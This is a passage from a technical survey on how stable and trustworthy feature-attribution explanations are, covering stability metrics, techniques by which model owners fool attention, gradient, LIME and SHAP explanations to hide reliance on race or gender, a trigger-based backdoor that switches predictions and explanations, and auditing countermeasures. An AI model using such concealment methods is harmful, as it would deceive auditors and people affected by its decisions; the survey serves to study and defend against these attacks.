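The ResNet-50 that received smooth units after training has perfectly stable maps, but its accuracy is at chance level. In Dombrowski and colleagues' method, the original network makes the predictions, so users wouldn't notice the lost accuracy, even though the map would come from the smoothed network. A milder $\beta$ might reduce accuracy less.

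Training for smoothness avoids this mismatch, because the network that makes the predictions is also the one being explained. The gradient penalty made training about four times slower, while the larger learning rate added almost no training time. Neither method can be applied to a model that is already trained, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the gains often don't carry over to attention maps. A layer that can put nearly all its attention on one patch can also shift it all to another, and larger learning rates encourage attention to concentrate this way.

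For vision transformers, one alternative is denoised smoothing, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model. A replication study, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), supports the claim that the method makes explanations more stable under attack.

### Measuring how far a highlight has moved

Evaluators usually limit the size of the input change, according to a catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. A test's result also depends heavily on how they measure the distance between the explanations before and after the change.

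**Top-$k$ intersection** is the fraction of the top $k$ features that remain in the top $k$ after the input changes. If $S$ and $T$ are the sets of top $k$ features before and after the change, it is $|S \cap T|/k$. Pruthi and colleagues measured the same overlap between methods.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the features, so it can be a poor measure of whether the highlights moved. Suppose 20 words are highlighted in a 200-word review. If they keep their exact ranks while the other 180 words, whose scores are all close to zero, shuffle at random, the correlation falls to about 0.27 even though the same words are highlighted. If the top 20 words instead swap places with the next 20, in order, none of the original words are still highlighted, but the correlation is 0.99.

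**Largest change within a radius**, or max-sensitivity, is

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

where $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $x'$ must get the same prediction as $x$. In the sine example, the gradient changes by up to 2 within a radius of 0.0079 and by up to 4 within twice that radius, where the score for $x_2$ reaches −2. A tester who ignores signs would find a maximum of 2 in both cases. Multiplying all attributions by ten also multiplies the result by ten, so comparing methods requires a common scale. Trying a few random changes gives only a lower limit on the true maximum.

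Top-$k$ intersection has a further problem with images. If a highlight one pixel wide traces the edge of a petal and then shifts sideways by one pixel, the intersection can fall to 0, though a person would see no difference. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this is why random noise looks like a strong attack. Their correction also counts a pixel as retained if it lies close to one in the other set:

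$$\frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}$$

$N_w(S)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. A companion score swaps $S$ and $T$. They also propose choosing top pixels that are some distance apart, so that the highlight doesn't crowd into one part of the object. These are the results for random noise on ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, $k = 1{,}000$ and $w = 3$:

| Method | Top-$k$ intersection | Counting nearby pixels | Nearby pixels, spaced selection |
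|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Much of the apparent damage was therefore local movement. But the correction also makes a high score easier to get by chance. With $w = 3$, each pixel has a neighbourhood of 49 pixels, so 1,000 randomly scattered pixels cover about 62% of a 224 × 224 image. Two unrelated scattered highlights would score about 0.62, compared with 0.02 for top-$k$ intersection. The chance score is much lower if the highlighted pixels are clustered, and higher if they are spaced apart. A score of 0.79 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated maps would score.

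Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people and report that 70% of the answers agreed with the corrected measure. This is weak support for the measure, because they counted an answer as agreement if the person either saw the two maps as the same or preferred the map of the altered image. The correction is also unsuitable for text, where moving a highlight from "not" to the neighbouring "good" can reverse the highlight's meaning.

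### Requiring similar outputs as well as similar inputs

A model can respond quite differently to two images that look alike to a person. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Even when the predicted class stays the same, the model's confidence may fall substantially, and then the explanation probably should change.

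They therefore call two inputs similar only if they are close together and the model's raw score for the predicted class differs by at most $\delta$. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the attributions of an image and those of similar images, so lower is better. A generative network, trained separately for each image, produces the similar images, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

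To test the measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a poor network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while max-sensitivity changed the order. They take this as evidence that their measure reflects the method and not the network. However, consistency alone is weak evidence, because the measure as defined uses raw distances, and a method whose scores are always small would do well on every network.

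They also chose a large $\delta$, using 5 in their examples. With two classes and one raw score fixed at 0, lowering the other from 5 to 0 takes the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.50, and few people would call those outputs similar. A tester could use a much smaller limit. Even an exact match wouldn't guarantee that the model reached both outputs the same way, since different calculations can give the same result.

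### Results on current image models

In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues published *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which compares 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They scaled every map to a range of 0 to 1 and estimated max-sensitivity from three small random changes to each image. Lower max-sensitivity means the maps are more stable.

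| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Attention rollout | | 0.09 | | |

SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient on all eight models. Integrated gradients was less stable than the plain gradient on six of them, so its good 2017 result under deliberate attack doesn't extend to random changes on these networks. Grad-CAM was among the most stable methods on Swin-B and among the least stable on EfficientViT-B2, so a stability result for one model may not hold for another.

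The averages come from one run, and a few extreme images dominate some of them, such as VarGrad's average of 73.5 on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues recommend medians for such cases. The results also conflict with those of Mehrpanah and colleagues, who found the gradient steadier on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. The two studies used differently trained networks, and one measured the worst change in direction while the other measured changes in scaled maps under random noise.

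### Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked. The gradient correctly measures a network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the change. If the two maps differ, the network itself is fragile. In the sine example, the slope for $x_2$ really is 2 at one point and 0 at the other.

The argument against the gradient is that few people want to know about such small changes. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from 0 to 1, $x_1$ can move the output by 1 and $x_2$ by only 0.02. A highlight on $x_2$ is correct about the slope but misleading about which input matters. A doctor who reads a highlight as the reason for a diagnosis also expects that reason to hold for a second scan that looks identical.

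But a highlight should sometimes move after a small input change. Suppose a loan model uses only savings for applicants under 25 and only salary for everyone else. An applicant with enough of both is approved the day before her 25th birthday and the day after. Her data have barely changed and the output is the same, but the model now uses her salary instead of her savings, so a highlight that stayed on savings would be wrong even though it was stable.

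Removing features can help tell these cases apart. In the loan model, deleting savings reverses the decision on the first day but not on the second, so the model's behaviour has changed along with the highlight. In the sine example, setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output by at most 0.01 before and after the move, so the user cannot infer the effect of removing $x_2$ from the jump in the gradient. As with other removal tests, the results can mislead when features are redundant or the altered inputs are unnatural.

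A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. A method that always gives a review's opening words the same scores, like the worthless highlight described earlier, has a top-$k$ intersection and rank correlation of 1 and a largest change of 0. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region. Attention rollout was the most stable method that Nishankar and colleagues tested on ViT-B/16, but its top pixel fell inside a box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. Grad-CAM was far less stable on that network, but its top pixel fell inside the box in 93% of images. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in Kiourti and colleagues' comparison, but its scores corresponded least well to the effects of removing pixels.

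### Running a stability test

A test for ordinary use should start from changes that could really happen, such as a second scan, image compression, a typo or a synonym. The tester has to check that each text edit preserves the meaning, because text has no equivalent of changing every pixel slightly.

1. Run the explanation several times on the unchanged input. *SAM* (2020) shows that LIME's maps vary with the random seed alone, so some movement may have nothing to do with the input.
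2. Make many small changes and keep those that preserve the predicted class and hold the confidence within a limit set beforehand. Report how many failed, since a high number is a finding about the model.
3. Compare the highlights using top-$k$ intersection and, for images, the version that counts nearby pixels. Compute the same scores for maps of unrelated inputs to find the chance level.
4. Report the median and the worst cases as well as the average.
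5. Where a highlight moved, remove the old and new highlighted features from both inputs to see whether the model's behaviour moved too.
6. Run a test of faithfulness on the same highlights, and include a constant highlight as a control.

If someone might tamper with the inputs, testing random changes isn't enough. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, deliberate changes moved the highlights much further than random ones of the same size, so the tester also needs to search within the permitted radius for the change that moves them most. Failing to find a damaging change doesn't prove that the highlights are safe, because a better search might find one.

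## Detecting models whose highlights conceal what they use

A company can hide what its model relies on by altering the model, without changing the inputs, so that the decisions stay almost the same while the highlights point to other features. The wrapper that inflates removal scores also alters a model, but it generally leaves the highlights as they were. The person checking the highlights may be a regulator or a rejected applicant who has no reason to trust the company. What to check depends on the explanation method, because each method leaves a different part of the model's behaviour unexamined.

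### Low attention on words the model uses

Many different sets of attention weights can lead to the same predictions, so a model's owner can train it towards a set that gives the incriminating words almost no weight. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) did this on four classification tasks where they knew which words a model needed. In one, the model reads a short biography and classifies the person as a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, which encouraged the models to use gender.

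In the two biography tasks, the forbidden words were those indicating gender. In a sentiment task that added an irrelevant sentence to each review, they were the words of the review itself. In letters of recommendation, they were the student's rank and percentile. The table shows the stronger of two levels of manipulation. A BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. BERT has many parallel sets of attention weights, called heads, and its figures are for the head that gives the forbidden words the most attention.

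| Task and model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Accuracy, ordinary | Attention on them, ordinary | Accuracy, manipulated | Attention on them, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 61.0% | 0.07% |
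| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.2% | under 0.001% |
| Letters, BiLSTM | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 74.2% | under 0.01% |

The first column of figures makes the result convincing, because a classifier can reach only 63.3% without the gender words. One that reaches 100% must be using them, however little attention it gives them. The same comparison shows that concealment may have failed for the manipulated BiLSTM on the letters, where it did no better than a model without the ranks and percentiles. Its low attention to the ranks and percentiles may accurately reflect how little it uses them.

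Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students highlights on 50 examples from each of three BiLSTM occupation models. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although the model was about as accurate and still used gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Three people are too few to estimate how often such highlights would deceive an auditor, but the students agreed almost perfectly with one another.

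Looking at more attention weights wouldn't have helped, since even BERT's most attentive head gave the forbidden words almost no attention. Setting those words' attention to zero and rerunning the model can also fail to show that it uses them. When the researchers did this to the manipulated BiLSTM, it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of biographies, because information about the pronouns had already spread to neighbouring words. The test did work on a simpler model with attention directly over the word vectors, whose accuracy fell to about 50%. In that model, longer vectors for the forbidden words had made up for their small attention weights. A pronoun with a weight of 0.01 and a vector of length 50 contributes as much to the weighted sum as a word with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1.

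### Explanations built from unrealistic records

To explain a model's output for one row of a table, LIME and SHAP query the model with altered copies of that row. LIME may add random noise to every value, while SHAP replaces some values with those from reference records. The copies can describe impossible people, such as a defendant with 2.4 previous arrests. The model's outputs for such records shape the explanation but never affect a real defendant, so an owner can make the model behave harmlessly on them and discriminate on realistic records.

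*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) tested this with classifiers that used a single sensitive feature to decide real cases, but one or two harmless features to decide the altered copies. On COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 defendants in Florida, the sensitive feature was race. The table shows how often the explanation no longer ranked the sensitive feature first.

| Dataset and sensitive feature | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
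|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime, white share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit, gender | 91% | 85% | |

When the attack used one harmless feature, race still ranked second or third in LIME's explanations on COMPAS about as often as any other feature, so an auditor would have no particular reason to suspect it. SHAP was harder to manipulate because its scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads the credit over several, and some of it may go to race.

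Hiding the use of race from SHAP also changed some real decisions. On COMPAS, the altered classifier made the same decision as the original for 91% of defendants, compared with 100% for the version designed to mislead LIME. If the harmless feature matches the race-based decision half the time, 9% disagreement implies that the classifier misclassified about 18% of real defendants as SHAP's queries.

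The classifiers in these experiments are extreme, since a real lender would rarely decide by one feature alone. This makes the feature's disappearance from the explanations more striking, but it also makes the classifiers easier to expose by other means.

### Gradients that describe only one point

A component that hardly changes the output can still have the steepest slope, like the sine term in the earlier example, $x_1 + 0.01\sin(200x_2)$. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows that an owner can combine a text model with a second one that dominates the gradients but leaves the predictions similar. In classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the combined models' gradients pointed to the first token or to stop words such as "the" and "of".

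A tester who has the weights and computes the gradients correctly will still get the misleading answer. But the tester can also make a larger change to an input and compare the result with what the gradient predicts. In the sine example, the slope of 2 implies that raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5 will raise the output by 1, but the output falls by 0.005. A mismatch like this shows that the gradient is a poor guide to larger changes. It doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive, since ordinary networks can have steep ripples too.

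### Changing the suspected feature directly

If an auditor suspects that a model uses gender, the most direct test is to change gender in the input and see whether the output changes. This works whatever the highlights show. The auditor has to make the change before the model processes the text, because afterwards information about gender may already have spread to the model's representations of other words.

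The changed input should still look natural. Replacing "Ms." with "Mr." and changing the pronouns to match produces a biography that a real person could have, whereas the model may treat a biography with every pronoun deleted as unusual. For a classifier like the ones Slack and colleagues built, swapping race in a real defendant's record would probably reverse the decision, because a realistic record usually still looks realistic after one yes-or-no value is changed.

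Swapping a feature tests only that feature. A lender may leave an applicant's race out of its model but include their postcode, which can indicate race. Swapping race would then change nothing. Changing the postcode as well would show that the model responds to where people live, but not whether postcode is standing in for race. The test also requires the auditor to suspect the right feature. In the attention experiments, the researchers knew which words to test because they had chosen the forbidden words themselves.

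### Making the queries more realistic

An auditor who wants to keep using LIME or SHAP can try to make the tools' queries harder to distinguish from real records. Slack and colleagues measured how accurately their classifier had to separate the two before concealment worked. LIME was very vulnerable once the classifier's F1 score reached about 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but the effect grew more gradually, and hiding race from it completely required very accurate separation. More realistic queries should lower the F1 score and so make the hidden feature reappear in the explanation.

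*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes three methods based on this idea. Neighborhood SHAP compares an input with similar reference records. EMaP alters inputs in a way that better preserves the shape of the data. CLIME, a variant of LIME, follows rules about which combinations of values are allowed, but an expert must write the rules and the data must be discrete. All three reduced the effect of the attack by Slack and colleagues.

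Realistic queries reveal little about how a model uses race when nearly all the records that resemble an applicant's also share her race.

### Detecting answers that clash with real cases

Carmichael and Scheirer use the unrealistic queries as evidence instead of avoiding them. A model that switches rules when it recognises a query will give that query a different answer from the one it gives to similar real people. Their method looks for such clashes:

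1. Collect realistic records independently of the model's owner, and get the model's decision on each.
2. For any further record, find its nearest neighbours among them. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the typical distance to neighbours that got the same decision as this record, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the typical distance to those that got the opposite one.
3. Give the record's decision the score

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

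4. Compare the scores of other real records with the scores of LIME's or SHAP's queries.

If the neighbours with the same decision are at a distance of 1 and the others at 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are reversed, the score is 0.25, and the decision looks out of place. The final comparison measures the area between the two distributions of scores, which is roughly the average score of the real records minus that of the queries. A large gap suggests that the model treats queries differently from real records.

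| Dataset | LIME, unaltered model | LIME, altered model | SHAP, unaltered model | SHAP, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every altered model under SHAP without a false alarm. For LIME, the usable range was only 0.11 to 0.12, because an unaltered model on one dataset scored almost as high as an altered model on another. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges after seeing the results, but an auditor has to set the threshold beforehand, and three unaltered models per method are a small basis for doing so. Those models also followed very simple rules, and a more complicated unaltered model may treat similar people differently often enough to raise a false alarm.

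The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding queries whose answers look out of place and drawing new ones until there are enough. On COMPAS, this brought race back among the most important features. The correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model used had fallen from 0.31 to 0.23 with one harmless feature and to 0.10 with two. The repair raised it to 0.30 and 0.31, respectively.

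These results all concern the attack by Slack and colleagues. The experiments don't show how well the test would work against an owner who knows about it and tries to avoid obvious clashes. They also assume that the owner doesn't know when the audit is taking place.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues found that a classifier designed to mislead LIME didn't mislead SHAP, while one designed to mislead SHAP had varying success against LIME. This suggests running both. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combine them in *SHLIME* by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They report that, on COMPAS, the combined explanation's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the classifier recognised queries with an F1 score of about 0.75, then declined gradually.

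The improvement over LIME seems modest. When Chauhan and colleagues repeated the original experiment, LIME alone also resisted the attack until about 0.75, so the combination's main benefit is its slower decline. They tested the combination only against classifiers built to mislead LIME or SHAP separately, not against any built to mislead the combination, and acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison.

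Multiplying the scores is also a strange way to find a hidden feature. In an example from Slack and colleagues, LIME's score for race fell from −0.42 to 0 after the attack. If SHAP had still given race a score of −0.3, the product would be 0, which would hide SHAP's correct result. Two negative scores would also give a positive product. An auditor would do better to investigate any feature that either method ranks highly. A large disagreement is also a reason to test further, though the methods often disagree on unaltered models too.

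### Explaining decisions the model has already made

A model can't recognise a query that nobody sends. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, compute feature attributions from records of real inputs and the decisions they received. They ask how much knowing a feature's value improves a prediction of the decision. To find out, they fit one simple model to all the records, hiding random subsets of the features during training. For every subset $J$ of visible features, the model should satisfy

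$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the decision on input $x$, $G$ is the starting guess when no features are visible, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability. The attribution for feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$, the average change in the prediction from learning its value.

Rawal and colleagues tested the method on credit and criminal-justice models built with the attack by Slack and colleagues. In each of ten experiments, it ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of explanations, and in six experiments the figure was 100%. With one exception, the figures for LIME and SHAP were no higher than 5%, and even in that case they ranked a decoy first more often than the sensitive feature.

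That result is strong but partly expected, because the attack changes the model's outputs on artificial queries and this method doesn't use any. Other kinds of concealment could still defeat it. The attributions measure what predicts the decision, which may differ from what the model used. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and one ethnic group has lower incomes on average. Knowing an applicant's ethnicity then helps predict the decision when income is hidden, so the method gives ethnicity some credit even though the model never receives it. That credit may matter to a regulator concerned with unequal outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model used ethnicity.

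The simple model can also make the opposite error and give a score of 0 to features that affect the decision. Suppose a model approves an application when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing only one feature leaves the chance of approval at one half, so the simple model gives both features a score of 0. But changing either one alone always reverses the decision, and SHAP would give each feature 0.25 for an approved applicant.

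Rawal and colleagues altered diabetes records so that age had no correlation with the disease. Their method gave age almost no importance, while LIME and SHAP gave it some. The researchers count their method's result as a success because they wanted to learn about diabetes. But for someone auditing the model, LIME and SHAP may have been right, because the model could have been using age in combination with other features.

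When auditors can't query a system, they often train a second model to mimic its recorded outputs and apply SHAP to the mimic. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings this way and found that SHAP's results depended on which mimic they used, even though all the mimics were 69% to 72% accurate. Their own method doesn't use a separate mimic, and it also identified "sold by Amazon" as important, which the mimic-based explanations had missed. But it still fits a model to the outputs, and nobody outside Amazon knows which features the rankings actually use.

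Any explanation based on recorded decisions also depends on who chose the records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work showing that someone can select a sample that stays close to the original data but makes a biased system look fair. An auditor should therefore draw the sample themselves or demand the complete log.

### What an auditor can learn from queries alone

Suppose an auditor can send any input but see only the decision. If the model always gives the same decision for the same input, one realistic pair of applications that differ only in race and get different decisions proves that the model responds to race, whatever its highlights show.

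Showing that a model never responds to race is much harder. If swapping race changes no decisions for 3,000 randomly drawn applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change the decision for fewer than about one applicant in 1,000. This holds only if the model behaves the same way in the audit as in ordinary use, and it doesn't cover inputs that hardly ever occur. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes models whose predictions and explanations look normal until a particular pattern appears in the input. The pattern switches both to ones the attacker chose. A random sample of ordinary inputs would almost certainly miss it. The countermeasures above address a different kind of attack, so their results are little evidence of how well they would work against this one.

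Popoola and Sheppard argue for a more general limit in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (May 2026). They claim that for any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair model with identical explanations, so no such method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They only sketch the proof, which uses a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on all other inputs. The auditor cannot distinguish it from the fair model because both return the same output to every query the auditor makes.

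The sketch has a gap, because Popoola and Sheppard define unfairness by whether explanations differ between groups. If both models get the same explanation for every input, they should be equally fair by that definition. The argument makes sense if "unfair" refers to how the model treats real people, but even then it requires audit queries that differ from ordinary inputs. An owner can't use this trick on an auditor who submits ordinary applications through the usual channel, unless something else, such as the account or the timing, identifies the auditor. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that an auditor can't certify a model using a clean explanation built from recognisable queries.

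Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, identify a problem that remains even when nobody tampers with the model. A bank that rejects a loan applicant has an interest in giving an explanation that she can't use to contest the decision. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice may be easy to defend. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations for the same person could be quite different. A bank with two such models could deploy whichever had the more convenient explanations.

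The choice of reference data can hide a feature just as easily. If SHAP compares an applicant only with people of her own race, race gets a score of 0 however the model uses it, because the replacement value is always the same as her own. The auditor should therefore choose the reference data as well as the method.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that auditors would usually do better to test a model's decisions directly, since they can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with those decisions. That seems right when the question is whether a model discriminates. But a person contesting one decision still needs to know where to start, and a highlight can suggest a feature to test, provided that the lack of a highlight on other features isn't taken as evidence that the model didn't use them.

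### What further access adds

An auditor with access to the training data can train comparison models with and without the suspected feature. If only the models trained with the feature match the audited model's accuracy, that is evidence that the audited model uses it, as in the attention experiments. The comparison is less useful when other features contain the same information. With a complete log of real decisions, the auditor can also check whether the model gave the public the same answers it gives during the audit.

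An auditor with the code and weights can run the model privately, so the owner can't see which inputs are being tested. Bordt and colleagues say that code review could in principle detect explicit attacks, such as a separate program that recognises queries. It is much less helpful for detecting manipulation through choices that look legitimate, such as preferring one accurate classifier to another. A large network has too many weights to read, so the auditor still needs to run tests. But having the weights makes some tests more powerful, because the auditor can search for inputs that expose a hidden dependence instead of waiting for a random sample to contain one.

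None of this guarantees that the model under examination is the one the company uses. Cryptography could help. A company can publish a short fingerprint that commits it to one exact set of weights, then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. The proof shows that the committed model produced the decision, without revealing the weights. Such proofs take a lot of computation for large networks. They would stop the company from showing the auditor one model and using another on the public, but they wouldn't catch a model that behaves differently on queries recognisable as an audit, because the committed model produced every output. A company could also prove a specific property, such as that race isn't among the model's inputs, if someone can state the property precisely enough. That proof wouldn't show whether the model infers race from the postcode.

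## Scoring explanations by what a student model learns from them

An auditor who uses a highlight to decide which feature to test is using it to predict what the model will do. If highlights show how a model reaches its outputs, someone who studies enough of them should get better at predicting its outputs on new inputs. Pruthi and colleagues use this idea to score explanations in *Evaluating Explanations*, which also measured how little different methods' highlights overlap. They train a second model with the highlights and measure how much this improves its predictions of the first model's outputs.

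Their example is a university's admissions committee. An applicant who wants to know how it decides can read past applications and their outcomes. Reasons for those outcomes would help if they made the applicant better at predicting future decisions. A stock phrase such as "we received far too many applications" wouldn't help, because it adds no information beyond the outcome.

### Training one student with explanations and one without

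The model being explained is the teacher, and a learner trained to imitate it is a student. The test has four steps:

1. Run the teacher on $n$ inputs and record its outputs. The true labels play no part, so a good student also copies the teacher's mistakes.
2. Train one student on the inputs and outputs alone.
3. Train another student of the same design on the same inputs and outputs, together with the teacher's explanations.
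4. Give both students new inputs without explanations, and count how often each gives the teacher's output.

The result of the last step is the simulation accuracy,

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\bigr]$$

where $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_S$ is the student, and the term in braces counts as 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. If $\hat D$ is the training set without explanations and $\hat E$ the same set with them, the value of the explanations is

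$$A(f_{S,\hat E},\, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat D},\, f_T)$$

If the student trained with explanations matches the teacher on 925 of 1,000 new reviews and the student trained without them matches it on 900, the explanations raise agreement by 2.5 percentage points. Both students see only intact reviews, so the score avoids the off-distribution inputs that are a problem for removal tests. Like ROAR, though, it evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular highlight is right.

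### Two ways to learn from a highlight

Pruthi and colleagues tried two training methods. Attention regularisation pushes the student's attention towards the highlighted words by adding a penalty to its usual loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}})$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted tokens and gives almost none to the rest, $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own attention, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two words of a four-word review are highlighted, a student that attends equally to all four has a divergence of 0.69. A student that gives each highlighted word 0.45 and each other word 0.05 has a divergence of 0.11.

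In multitask learning, the student has to predict the highlight as well as the output. It minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\log p(\hat y_i \mid x_i; \theta) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i; \phi, \theta)\bigr]$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the teacher's output on input $x_i$ and $e_i$ marks which tokens are highlighted. Both tasks share the parameters $\theta$, while $\phi$ belongs to the highlighting task alone. If learning to find the highlighted words gives the shared part of the network a better representation of the review, the student's predictions should improve too. This method also works for students without attention.

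### Why the explanations disappear before the test

Suppose a method highlights the first tenth of a review's words for one output and the second tenth for the other. These highlights are worthless as explanations, yet a student could use them to reach 100% accuracy without reading the reviews. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds highlights to the student's input and argues that they contain no additional information, but this example shows that the choice of words to highlight can reveal the label.

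An explanation can encode the teacher's output in the position of an otherwise worthless highlight. Withholding highlights at test time removes the benefit of this code, because the student already has the teacher's output during training and has no highlight to decode during the test.

Another way to cheat would be to send the student all of the teacher's weights as the "explanation". The student could copy them and imitate the teacher perfectly, but nobody would have learned anything. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words. They also use students whose architectures differ from the teacher's, so the students can't copy its weights.

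An explanation's required form is the main limit on how much information it can carry. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to highlight 20 tokens in a 200-token review, so one highlight can hold at most about 90 bits. A thousand highlights could hold 90,000 bits, far fewer than the 3.5 billion bits in the weights of BERT-base (110 million parameters of 32 bits each). But 90,000 bits would be enough to list the teacher's outputs on 90,000 other reviews, if the student had those reviews and could decode the list. The two training methods treat a highlight only as a set of marked words, so a student trained with them wouldn't decode it. An evaluator should therefore choose the students and their training methods independently of whoever supplies the highlights.

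### Results on film reviews

The teacher was the BERT sentiment classifier trained on IMDb. Pruthi and colleagues highlighted the top 10% of tokens with each of seven attribution methods, so that every method marked the same amount of text. They trained students based on BERT-base, BERT-large, and BiLSTMs with and without an attention layer. The table shows simulation accuracy, in per cent, for four of the fourteen combinations of student, training method and number of examples.

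| Highlight | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 1,000 examples | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation, 1,000 | Plain BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Worthless | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Gradient (length) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
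| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 74.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |

In the first column, attention highlights raise the student's accuracy from 91.5% to 93.9%, and the worthless highlights lower it to 82.8%. The fall makes sense because attention regularisation trains the student to attend to the opening of a review, and which part of the opening it should attend to depends on the answer it has to predict.

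The size of the test set determines how much weight the smaller differences can bear. With 1,000 independent test reviews, the standard error of the 91.5% would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.915 \times 0.085}{1000}} \approx 0.009$$

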